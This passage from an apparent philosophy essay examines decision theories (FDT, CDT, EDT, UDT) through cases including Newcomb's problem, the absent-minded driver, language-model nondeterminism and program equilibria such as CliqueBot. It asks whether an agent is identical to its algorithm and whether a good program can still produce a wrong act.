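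Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 80, and not existing 0. Let *r* be the chance that he wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against children. Not having children is then worth 100 × (1 − *r*), so FDT recommends having them whenever *r* is above 20%. The replacement supposition changes only what kind of agent he is, not his father's choice, so it recommends the childless life.

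The fullest version of the replacement supposition is Jessica Taylor's "policy-dependent source code". In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes act X. It later runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot still wants to say that it could have taken act Y, but if it supposes that A returned Y, it supposes something impossible. Taylor says that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked.

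On this account, what the robot observes early depends on what it does later, or at least on its whole policy. Taylor accepts this and gives up the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier acts. She also thinks her account deals with the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. The agent may prove that code A takes the five, but if it took the ten, its code would not be A. The proof therefore doesn't stop the agent from evaluating the ten, and the agent would not need the chicken rule.

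Taylor previously preferred a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While an agent is unsure what it will do, it can work out what follows from each act. Once it knows its act, everything follows vacuously from the acts it doesn't take. Taylor came to see this as a problem because agents know different things, which makes it hard for one to judge another's act. If nonrealism is true, a critic who already knows the program's output may have nothing to compare it with, which would support the one-standard view.

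In the comments, Demski objected that policy-dependent source code only moves the contradictions further back. For example, code B might be inconsistent with how the programmers wrote the program. Taylor replied that in the imagined world the programmers wrote it differently, and that something earlier explains why. The chain of explanations ends in different initial conditions, random events or laws of nature, none of which contradict logic.

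Demski was more worried that such a world might be very unlike ours. Suppose a program has learned over many rounds that the left path yields 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite the same experience. Perhaps programs like that mostly exist in worlds where this history is a fluke and the right path usually yields 100. The program might then go right, although nothing in its own world suggests that it should.

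Taylor answered that the function supposition requires an even stranger world, in which a program that always maximises its reward goes right when left is obviously better. She thought it more natural to conclude that a program that goes right isn't a maximiser. She expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat an act as evidence of what sort of agent performed it. Demski said he found the approach more plausible than he had at first, but still expected his problem to arise. Taylor agreed that her theory was not yet well worked out, but said it had an advantage because there is a strong theoretical obstacle to a good theory of logical counterfactuals and no such obstacle for policy-dependent source code.

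### Betting on one's own determinism

Kment also arrives at a partly evidential theory, but he starts from a case of Arif Ahmed's that is a problem for CDT. In this case, someone who is certain that determinism is true must decide whether to raise an arm. Either choice amounts to a bet on P, the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature guarantee that the arm will stay down.

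| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in either column, and nobody can affect what happened yesterday, so CDT recommends raising it. But under determinism P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so anyone who raises it loses $1 and anyone who keeps it down wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think the rational choice is to keep it down.

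The case is easy to adapt to a program if we let P be the claim that the program's code returns DOWN on this input. Under the glitch supposition, winning $10 is then a real possibility, in which the code returns DOWN but the arm goes up. But no program can win the $10 when its code works normally, so the glitch supposition seems to grade the act wrongly here.

Kment's solution is to judge an option by possible worlds in which the agent takes it and every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. The agent should also assume that the option is compatible with those facts. It should therefore use EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine its act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. The option's overall value is an average of the two assessments, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks each assumption is.

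In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours ONE by $979,000 and CDT favours TWO by $1,000. If the predictor is equally accurate on both assumptions, and the agent gives probability *d* to the unaffected facts determining its act, ONE is better when 979,000*d* > 1,000(1 − *d*), which holds whenever *d* is above about 0.1%. A program's code, its input and the laws of nature were in place before it chose. If the program is certain that these determine its output, *d* is 1 and it should follow EDT and choose ONE. Kment acknowledges that his theory requires rejecting the dominance principle behind orthodox CDT's verdicts, and he proposes a restricted version of that principle.

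An act can still be evaluated differently from the program that produces it. In Bomb, EDT recommends Right, although LEFT was the better entry for the program to have before the prediction. So on Kment's account, a deterministic program that returns ONE in the standard Newcomb's problem acts rightly, but the program with the best policy for Bomb can act wrongly.

The account is also easier to apply to a program that knows only that its code determines its act than to one that has already worked out which act that is. If the program has proved that it returns ONE, returning TWO is incompatible with unaffected facts that it knows. It then cannot use its evidence to evaluate TWO, unless it goes back to the probabilities it had before it found the proof.

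### Recent attempts to avoid or defend impossible worlds

Pragmatic FDT, a variant that appeared in July 2026, is meant to keep FDT's recommendations without a theory of counterpossibles. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that probably compute the same thing as its own decision process, allowing for differences in how they label inputs and outputs. For each match, it finds the policy that would do best if the matching process changed along with its own, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If the weighted result beats CDT's option, the agent follows the new policy. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

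In Newcomb's problem, a program could look for evidence that the predictor really simulates it, for example by testing her on varied inputs. Suppose she is always right if she simulates it, and her prediction is unrelated to its choice if she doesn't. Returning ONE then earns $999,000 more than returning TWO if she simulates the program, and $1,000 less if she doesn't. The program should therefore return ONE if the probability that she simulates it is above 0.1%. If the predictor relied on a gene that merely correlates with two-boxing, there would be no simulation to find, and the program would return TWO.

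Under pragmatic FDT, the agent still supposes that the same function has a different output in more than one place. The theory avoids contradictions by fixing in advance what the agent may vary and by stopping its reasoning before it derives anything absurd. That may be enough for an engineer. But a critic of CDT also needs a reason to think this is the right supposition for judging an act, and the procedure's success at winning money doesn't provide one.

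Schmied, in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), argues that FDT's supporters need to give such a reason openly. Everyone agrees, he says, that it is good to become an agent who refuses blackmail before any blackmailer turns up. The real disagreement concerns someone who is already facing a threat and has never thought about the question, or an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can commit itself to anything. He sees three ways to make sense of refusing in that situation:

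- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing, the agent can prevent the blackmail there.
- Refusing makes the present reality impossible, so that the blackmail never happened.
- The agent may be the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens, and not the person who receives the threat.

Schmied thinks that something like these ideas is true, but he says they are metaphysical claims that most people wouldn't immediately accept. One reply is that every decision theory considers things that won't happen, since an agent takes only one of its options. Schmied answers that other theories consider only situations that the agent could make real by choosing differently, while FDT also asks the agent to imagine that its choice could make its own present situation impossible. According to the introduction to his series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a further post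 argues that this metaphysics is true.

A supporter of FDT could decline all three options and rely on Demski's standard for right acts, which doesn't require believing in other branches or a changeable past. But if the blackmailed agent doesn't already accept that standard, the standard gives it no new reason to refuse.

Wei Dai commented that his first post on UDT explicitly described a decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, all of which might exist. He thinks this fits well with ignoring observations when choosing a policy, because the worlds that the agent didn't observe may be just as real. But he said it seems to make no sense to suppose that worlds with false mathematics also exist. If he is right, belief in other worlds might help justify refusing the blackmailer, but it wouldn't explain what it means for a fixed function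 to return TWO when it actually returns ONE.

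## Whether a running machine is identical to an algorithm

A function that returns ONE for some input can't also return TWO for that input, but a cosmic ray can make a machine take both boxes when its code specifies taking only one. This is awkward for the premise that the agent is its algorithm, because an algorithm can't malfunction.

### Function, code and machine

The premise that an agent is identical to its algorithm is easier to accept while "algorithm" stays vague. The word could mean the function, which pairs each input with an output. The short program for Newcomb's problem and the long one that calculates both averages compute the same function. It could also mean the code, a set of instructions that can sit unused on a disk or run in a thousand places at once. Or it could mean the machine that runs the code at a particular time and place, which is the only one of the three that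 can pick up a box.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the relation between algorithms and machines as a problem in its own right. Philosophers have to explain how a physical thing can implement an algorithm if algorithms are abstract objects, or how it can satisfy one if they are only descriptions. A few physicists hold that the universe is made of computation, which would make a machine a computation. But the cosmic ray would then be part of the computation too, and the result would still differ from what the programmer wrote.

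Accounts of physical computation differ on what happens when a machine programmed to compute a function *f* malfunctions and produces something else. On a causal account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the machine has computed some other function *g*. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of carrying out a computation, and the malfunctioning machine has failed to do so.

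A supporter of the one-standard view could use the causal account to say that the machine hit by the cosmic ray briefly ran a different algorithm, *g*, which returned TWO, so the act matched the algorithm. But this makes the premise trivial, since some algorithm will match whatever the machine does. In the same way, a tired person who breaks a rule still follows the rule "do this unless tired". The engineer also graded *f*, not *g*. On the mechanistic account, the code was good but the machine didn't do what the code specified, so the code's grade doesn't carry over to what the machine did.

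### Two calculators

Even when a machine works perfectly, it can be unclear which algorithm it runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it reverses every sign, so it displays −7336 when the ordinary one displays 7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign abroad marks a positive number and its absence marks a negative one, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is correct.

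He uses the case to argue against FDT. If it is a matter of interpretation whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's algorithm, FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

Engineers know a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a logic gate behaves like this:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | +5 V | 0 V |
| +5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
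| +5 V | +5 V | +5 V |

An electronic gate outputs +5 V when both its inputs are +5 V, and 0 V otherwise. If +5 V stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 V stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) concludes from this example that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) concludes only that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics don't determine which function it computes.

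The usual reply is that something about the gate stays the same under both readings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) separates the labels an observer gives a system's states from the causal pattern that takes the system from one state to the next, and points out that "the labelling does not make the gate switch." A commenter on MacAskill's critique gave a similar answer about the calculators, which he called isomorphic. If the agent outputs "two-box" and the predictor's simulation outputs "deux boites", the agent can still ask what happens when both outputs change together.

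That seems a good answer on behalf of FDT, because the agent's winnings depend on whether the predictor fills the box when she reads the simulation's output, whatever word it prints. It gives less support to the premise that the agent is its algorithm. The commenter admits that the agent and the simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but sets these differences aside because they are irrelevant to Newcomb's problem. He would count the difference in speed in a problem where speed mattered. An agent can reasonably use different descriptions of itself for different problems, but what the agent *is* shouldn't depend on which problem someone has in mind.

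### Does a rock run every program?

Some philosophers have argued that interpretation is far freer than the calculators suggest. John Searle claimed in 1992 that any sufficiently complex object can be described as implementing any computation. Hilary Putnam had offered a proof in 1988 of a related claim about finite automata, abstract machines that move between a limited number of states. The strongest form of that claim covers automata without inputs or outputs.

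Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same labelling method works for any other automaton of this kind. If running an algorithm takes no more than this, every agent runs every algorithm, and the premise that an agent is identical to its algorithm does not specify which algorithm that is.

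Chalmers replies that the rock matches only the one sequence of states it happened to go through. To implement an automaton, a system must also be one that would move to state B if it were in state A, whatever the conditions around it, and the same must hold for states that never come up. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this.

But Chalmers shows that the reply doesn't entirely remove the problem. A system that contains a clock and a dial with enough settings passes his test for implementing every automaton without inputs. The result for automata with inputs is weaker but matters more here. If a machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every finite automaton that would give the same outputs. In his example, such a machine that always prints zero would also implement an automaton that checks whether a number is prime and then prints zero regardless.

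By this test, a machine running the short program for Newcomb's problem could also count as running the long one if it had a dial and a record of its inputs. But it can't be identical to both algorithms. The test would determine only the policy they share.

Chalmers therefore requires more of a machine when the program's states have parts, as those of most real programs do. The machine must have a separate physical part for each part of the state, and these physical parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another as the program specifies. A machine running the long program would need one part to hold the average for ONE and another to hold the average for TWO. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program, and rocks do not. Piccinini's account also excludes rocks, because their parts do not have the function of computing.

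These replies make it plausible that there are facts about which steps a machine carries out, but they don't settle how to interpret the result. Chalmers says the mapping between a machine's inputs and outputs and the automaton's will need further restrictions, which he sets aside. MacAskill's calculators differ only in that mapping.

### Needing the facts anyway

Demski conceded in his comments on MacAskill's critique that FDT's dependence on facts about which algorithm a process runs is a big challenge for the theory. He was happy to accept this dependence because he thinks he needs such facts anyway, for example to reason about which of several copies he might be. He also thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computation going on in it, whatever it is made of. Anyone who denies that such facts exist has to give up this view of the mind.

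MacAskill could give up the view that computational structure is the basis of consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues from the AND/OR gate that it can't be. Demski's answer therefore shows what we would have to give up to agree with MacAskill, but not that MacAskill is wrong.

Even if Demski is right, he needs facts about when two processes, such as the agent and the predictor's simulation of it, run the *same* algorithm. Running the same algorithm doesn't make either process identical to that algorithm.

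### Which algorithm is a language-model agent?

With the AI agents now in use, it is hard to say even roughly which algorithm the agent would be. At the core is a language model, a network of numerical weights that reads a text and gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning a token's score *z* into a probability:

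probability of a token = exp(*z*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, ONE and TWO, and its score for ONE is higher by one point. It answers ONE 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. At a temperature of zero, engineers skip the random draw and always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The weights are the same in each case, so they don't determine the policy on their own.

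An agent built on the model also has a prompt, and usually a memory and some tools. A customer could turn a one-boxing agent into a two-boxing one by adding "never leave money behind" to the prompt. This leaves the algorithm unchanged if the prompt is part of the input, but creates a new agent if the prompt is part of the algorithm. If memory is also part of the algorithm, an agent that saves notes after every task becomes a new agent each time. Tools are even harder to classify, because the result of a web search depends on other people's computers.

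Any of these boundaries may be convenient for some purpose. But on the one-standard view, faulting the act means faulting the algorithm, and depending on the boundary, that could mean faulting the company that trained the weights or one sentence that a customer typed.

### One prompt, a thousand times

A language model's output can vary even under greedy decoding, which ought to make it repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

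The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so the scores shift slightly when the server is busier. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), such a shift can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

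None of this is random. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server would always give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests. But for a single user, the other requests aren't part of the input. So the algorithm fixes the output only if the input includes other users' requests at that moment as well as the agent's own situation.

He then rewrote the relevant routines so that a request's result no longer depended on the size of its batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34% with its own version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that in one case, a single request that needed repeatable output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests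 that such slowdowns may be why developers mostly keep the technique for debugging and verification.

How often answers diverge varies a good deal. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen model under five batch conditions. The output changed from token 58 onward in a batch of 8 copies of the prompt, but did not change in batches of 32 or 128. This shows only that divergence can happen. A model that answers a question about two boxes in a single word would probably give the same answer each time unless the scores were nearly tied. A model that reasons at length first has more chances to diverge, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small, early rounding differences in reasoning models can lead to different chains of thought.

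A predictor who had the agent's weights and prompt could therefore run them on a quiet server and get ONE, while the agent itself returned TWO on a busy server. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma could also choose differently, which would make them imperfect copies even though their code and prompts were the same.

### Programs that specify only probabilities

Rounding makes a machine's output vary, although its designers usually wanted one answer. At temperatures above zero, designers intend the output to vary. The code specifies only how likely each token is, and a random draw selects one.

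In practice the draw usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, whose starting number is called a seed. LMSYS's system lets users set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even above temperature zero. If the seed counts as input, the code still fixes the output. (Rounding can disturb this as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities themselves vary between runs, noticeably so when they lie between 0.2 and 0.8.)

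A truly random draw is a harder test of the premise. Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads the program's code perfectly and fills the opaque box whenever the code gives ONE a higher probability than TWO. Programs may set this probability to any whole percentage. The average winnings are then:

- ONE with probability 100%: $1,000,000
- ONE with probability 51%: $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490
- ONE with probability 50%: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

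Suppose the best program, which returns ONE 51% of the time, runs twice and returns ONE the first time and TWO the second. The code and input were the same in both runs, and the opaque box was full both times, but the second run won $1,000 more. Someone who says the second act was better can't be criticising the algorithm, because the same algorithm produced both acts and no other does better on average.

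Supporters of the one-standard view can answer that the program's choice was the 51% probability and the draw was luck. They would say the same about the agent who buys a coin to escape Death and ends up in the wrong city. This is consistent, and it seems right for the coin, which the agent bought to avoid choosing a city. But it changes what the view is about. If the choice is a set of probabilities, taking one box is no longer the program's choice, and the view either doesn't apply to it or must grade taking one box and taking both the same.

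### What survives of the premise

One defensible version of the premise treats the agent as a type, so that two machines running the same code are the same agent in the way that two printed copies are the same novel. A weak plot is a fault in the novel, but a torn page is a fault in only one copy. Similarly, a policy belongs to the type, while an act belongs to a single run, in which the box in front of the machine either contains a bomb or doesn't.

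Another is that the machine implements its algorithm except when something breaks. If the code also fixes a single output for each input, that is enough to support the argument's claim that the machine couldn't have acted otherwise with the same code and input. This holds for a simple program on reliable hardware. It also holds for a language model if its operators have set it up to give repeatable output and count everything that affects the answer as part of the code or the input.

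The one-standard view needs more than either version to show that the program is the only thing to grade, because the machine and what it does at a particular time and place are distinct from the program. Implementation up to error guarantees only that the act conforms to the code. A causal decision theorist can accept that and still call the act a mistake.

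## When the best acts and the best program agree

A critic may judge a program good but call one of its acts a mistake. Whether the two judgments can differ in this way depends partly on the environment. In the standard environments of planning theory they can't, because a program is the best available exactly when none of its acts could be improved. But this result relies on two features that other environments lack.

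### Bellman's principle

The standard environments are called Markov decision processes. In each state *s*, the agent takes an act *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the chance of reaching each new state depend only on *s* and *a*, not on anything that happened earlier. Later rewards count for less, because each step into the future multiplies their value by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is below 1. A program takes the current state as its input and returns an act. Two quantities describe how well it does:

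- V(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the program can expect from state *s* onwards.
- Q(*s*, *a*) is the total it can expect if it takes act *a* once in state *s* and then goes back to its own policy.

They are related by a simple equation:

Q(*s*, *a*) = the expected reward for *a* in *s* + γ × the average of V over the states that *a* may lead to

Bellman's principle, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, is that a policy is best from every state if and only if its act in each state has the highest Q of the acts available there. In symbols, V(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) for every *s*.

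For example, suppose a machine is either fresh or worn and γ is 0.9. Working earns $10 if the machine is fresh and $4 if it is worn, and leaves it worn. Repairing earns nothing and leaves it fresh. For a program that always works, V(worn) is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $40 and V(fresh) is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = $46. But repairing a worn machine once and then always working is worth 0.9 × 46 = $41.40, so the program makes a mistake whenever it works on a worn machine. If a programmer changes the program to repair worn machines, V(worn) rises to $47.37 and V(fresh) to $52.63. Working on a worn machine is now worth only $46.63, and repairing a fresh one only $47.37, so no act can be improved and the new program is the best possible.

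Checking one act at a time is enough to rule out improvements that require several changes together. Suppose a plan departs from the program's acts several times. After the last departure, the plan follows the program again, so that departure is a single act of the kind that Q already compares, and undoing it can't make the plan worse. The same argument then removes each earlier departure in turn. It extends to plans that never stop departing because discounting makes their distant departures have almost no effect on the plan's value. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a similar result for agents with perfect recall, who never forget what they have observed or done.

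This argument holds only if the world responds to acts and not to code. The equation for Q has no term for the program that chose the act, so a programmer can change what the program does in one state without changing how the world responds to any given act.

The argument also requires that one call of the program can vary without the others varying. A call is one occasion on which the program runs and returns a value. Calls in different states have different inputs, so the program can return different values for them. If the machine revisits a state, the program must give the same output as before, but the future from that state is also the same as on the last visit, so a change that helps on one visit helps on all of them.

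When both features are present, a causal decision theorist and an engineer will find fault with the same programs. Any flaw in the code would cause an inferior act in some state, though the program may never reach that state.

### A driver who can't tell two junctions apart

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, calls can't vary one at a time. A man in a bar is planning his drive home at night. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

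A program in the driver's place gets the same input at both junctions. If it continues with probability *p* each time, it reaches the motel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Its value is therefore:

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

A program that always exits gets 0, one that always continues gets 1, and one that tosses a fair coin at each junction gets 1.25 on average. The best program continues with probability 2/3 and gets 4/3 on average. Tossing a coin once in the bar would not help, because it would only choose between the programs worth 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising can beat every deterministic program only if the agent may face the same input twice on one path, a condition they call absentmindedness.

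Now consider the best program at a junction. It always reaches the first junction, but it reaches the second only 2/3 of the time. Over many trips, 3/5 of its calls therefore come at the first junction and 2/5 at the second. Suppose that it uses these fractions as its probabilities and assumes that any other call will continue with probability 2/3, whatever it does now. Its two acts are then worth:

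- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5
- exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Neither act is better, so the program makes no mistake by choosing between them at random. The best program passes this act-level test, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best program does so in any decision problem where an agent forgets.

They also consider a driver who reviews his whole plan at the junction. He keeps his probability of 3/5 that he is at the first junction, but varies the chance of continuing at both junctions together. Continuing with probability 1/3 now seems best, with an apparent value of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. But a program that continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would average only 1. Even if the driver revises his probabilities until they match his new plan, he ends up continuing with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

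The reason is that this calculation counts one effect twice. Suppose the driver slightly raises his probability of continuing. Per unit of the increase, the change has these effects on the value of a trip:

- The change at the first junction adds 4 − 3*p*, because exiting there is worth nothing and reaching the second junction is worth 4 − 3*p*.
- The change at the second junction subtracts 3*p*, because he gets there with probability *p* and the motel is worth 3 less than home.

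The act-level test counts each effect once, weighted by how often the call occurs, so the total is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at 2/3. A driver who varies both calls counts the loss at the second junction once when he imagines being at the first and planning ahead, and again when he imagines being at the second. His total is 4 − 9*p*, which is zero at 4/9.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning in the bar and acting at a junction involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, call this assumption plausible but not the only reasonable one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver think that changing his act now tells him nothing about what he will do later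 in identical circumstances. The question is harder to avoid for a program, because it is certain to use the same probabilities whenever it gets the same input.

Varying one call is a form of the glitch supposition, and varying both is a form of the function supposition. The function supposition also leads to 2/3 if the driver counts each trip once, however many junctions it includes. He can do this by giving each possible trip the probability it had in the bar and splitting that probability equally among the trip's junctions. A plan then has the same value at the junction as it had in the bar, 4*p* − 3*p*².

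These two ways of assigning probabilities belong with different theories of choice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies a test that combines CDT with counting calls ("thirding") and another that combines EDT with counting trips ("double halving"). Mixing these pairs can make the best program fail the test. If the driver counts trips, the probability that he is at the first junction is 2/3. If he then varies only one call, as CDT does, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3.

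Piccione and Rubinstein's reply also includes a version with an actual program. At each junction, the program computes the rational probability of continuing. The driver then types Y to use that probability or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program computes 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. If the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, typing N seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But the same reasoning would already have led him to type N at the first junction, so a driver who reasons this way gets 1 on average instead of 4/3.

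The best program and its acts also agree only if the program can randomise. The best deterministic program always continues, and gets 1. At a junction, an agent running it should consider itself equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. The best deterministic program therefore fails the act-level test, even though the only other one, which always exits, gets 0.

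### A bad program with faultless acts

The converse fails even for programs that can randomise. Suppose that a program runs twice on the same input, with no record of the other call, and that the two answers together determine a single payoff:

| | Second call returns A | Second call returns B |
|---|---|---|
| First call returns A | 2 | 0 |
| First call returns B | 0 | 1 |

The program "always A" gets 2 and the program "always B" gets 1, but "always B" still passes the act-level test. If the other call returns B, returning B gets 1 and returning A gets nothing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs for a game against an opponent who follows the same policy, and identifies one more program that passes. It returns A with probability 1/3, so either answer is worth 2/3 on average (1/3 × 2 for A and 2/3 × 1 for B). The program's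 own average is therefore also 2/3, which is the lowest of any possible program, even though it passes the test.

A theorem that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2022 explains why. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it for problems where every call is a call of the same program. A program passes the act-level test if and only if its average payoff has no initial upward slope as its probabilities shift towards any one act. In the two-call game, a program that returns A with probability *q* gets 2*q*² + (1 − *q*)² on average. This falls as *q* goes from 0 to 1/3 and then rises until *q* is 1. Every program with *q* between 0 and 2/3 does worse than "always B", and the test measures only the slope at the program being tested, so it can't detect that "always A" is better than "always B".

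*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that the slope can also be misleading about the value of distant programs. For the driver who always exits, the slope is 4, so extrapolating from it would give always continuing a value of 4, when its actual value is 1.

Recording the first answer would fix the problem, because it would turn the two-call game into a Markov decision process with three states: the start, after A, and after B. In the state after A, returning A earns a reward of 2 and returning B earns 0, so "always B" makes a mistake there. Once the program returns A in that state, returning A at the start is worth 2 and returning B is worth 1. Bellman's principle exposes the mistake because it applies to every state, including the state after A, which "always B" never reaches.

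Different inputs alone would not be enough, because "always B" would still pass if the program knew which call it was on but not what the other call had returned. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example in which an agent moves twice and forgets the first move, so that each half of an inferior plan is optimal given the other half.

People sometimes build forgetful agents on purpose. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) mentions a trusted mediator that forgets some of what the players tell it to protect their private information. A team whose members can't fully share what they know has the same structure as a single agent that forgets. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that every game of this kind has an outcome that passes an act-level test, but the two-call game shows that passing the test guarantees little.

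This is a problem for anyone who, like Bales, wants to grade procedures by the acts they lead to. Each act of "always B" is right given the rest of the program, but the program gets only half of what it could. In Bomb, by contrast, the best program seems to produce a wrong act. FDT gets the game right because it compares a payoff of 2 for returning A everywhere with 1 for returning B everywhere.

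The guarantee that the best program passes the act-level test also requires all the calls to share one payoff. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each copy wants only its own winnings, so the program that cooperates fails the test even though it does better than the one that defects.

### Opponents that read the code

Bellman's principle also relies on the world responding only to acts. This condition fails when players can read each other's programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that real agents can increasingly do this, since companies can read each other's bylaws and software can read other software's source code.

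The simplest opponent of this kind is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. To make the comparison, a program must either have access to its own code or be a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces games between submitted programs back to work by McAfee in 1984.

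With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs ($5 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, $10 for a lone defector), several programs do as follows against CliqueBot:

| Program | It returns | CliqueBot returns | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperate | cooperate | $5 |
| Always cooperate | cooperate | defect | $0 |
| Imitator | cooperate | defect | $0 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | $1 |

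The imitator contains a copy of CliqueBot's code and cooperates only with programs that match that copy. It therefore returns the same value as CliqueBot against every opponent, so the two have the same policy. But the imitator's code is different, so CliqueBot defects against it.

A program's value against CliqueBot therefore depends on more than its policy. UDT ranks policies, so it ranks CliqueBot and the imitator equally, although CliqueBot wins $5 and the imitator wins nothing. The table also counts against the most plausible form of the one-standard view, on which an act has the same grade as the matching entry in the program's policy. The first three programs have the same entry for this opponent and perform the same act, but an engineer would grade them differently.

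Supporters of that view could reply that CliqueBot poses an unfair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because it rewards programs for how they are written rather than for what they do. It seems reasonable not to require a theory of rational choice to handle such problems. But an engineer who expects to meet CliqueBot still has to decide which program to submit.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this decision into a game. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other and return acts, and the acts determine the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who submitted anything else would win at most $1 instead of $5. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. As *Formalization,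 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes, any stable pair of acts in the original game gives a program equilibrium if each player submits a program that always returns that player's act.

A general result is that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than it could get against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are all the achievable payoffs that give each player more than $1.

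Against an opponent who submits CliqueBot, CliqueBot is the best program to submit, even with the opponent's code held fixed. Cooperation between CliqueBots therefore doesn't depend on the two programs changing together, and submitting CliqueBot is the right act by global CDT. But once both programs are running, CDT favours defecting, as it does in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

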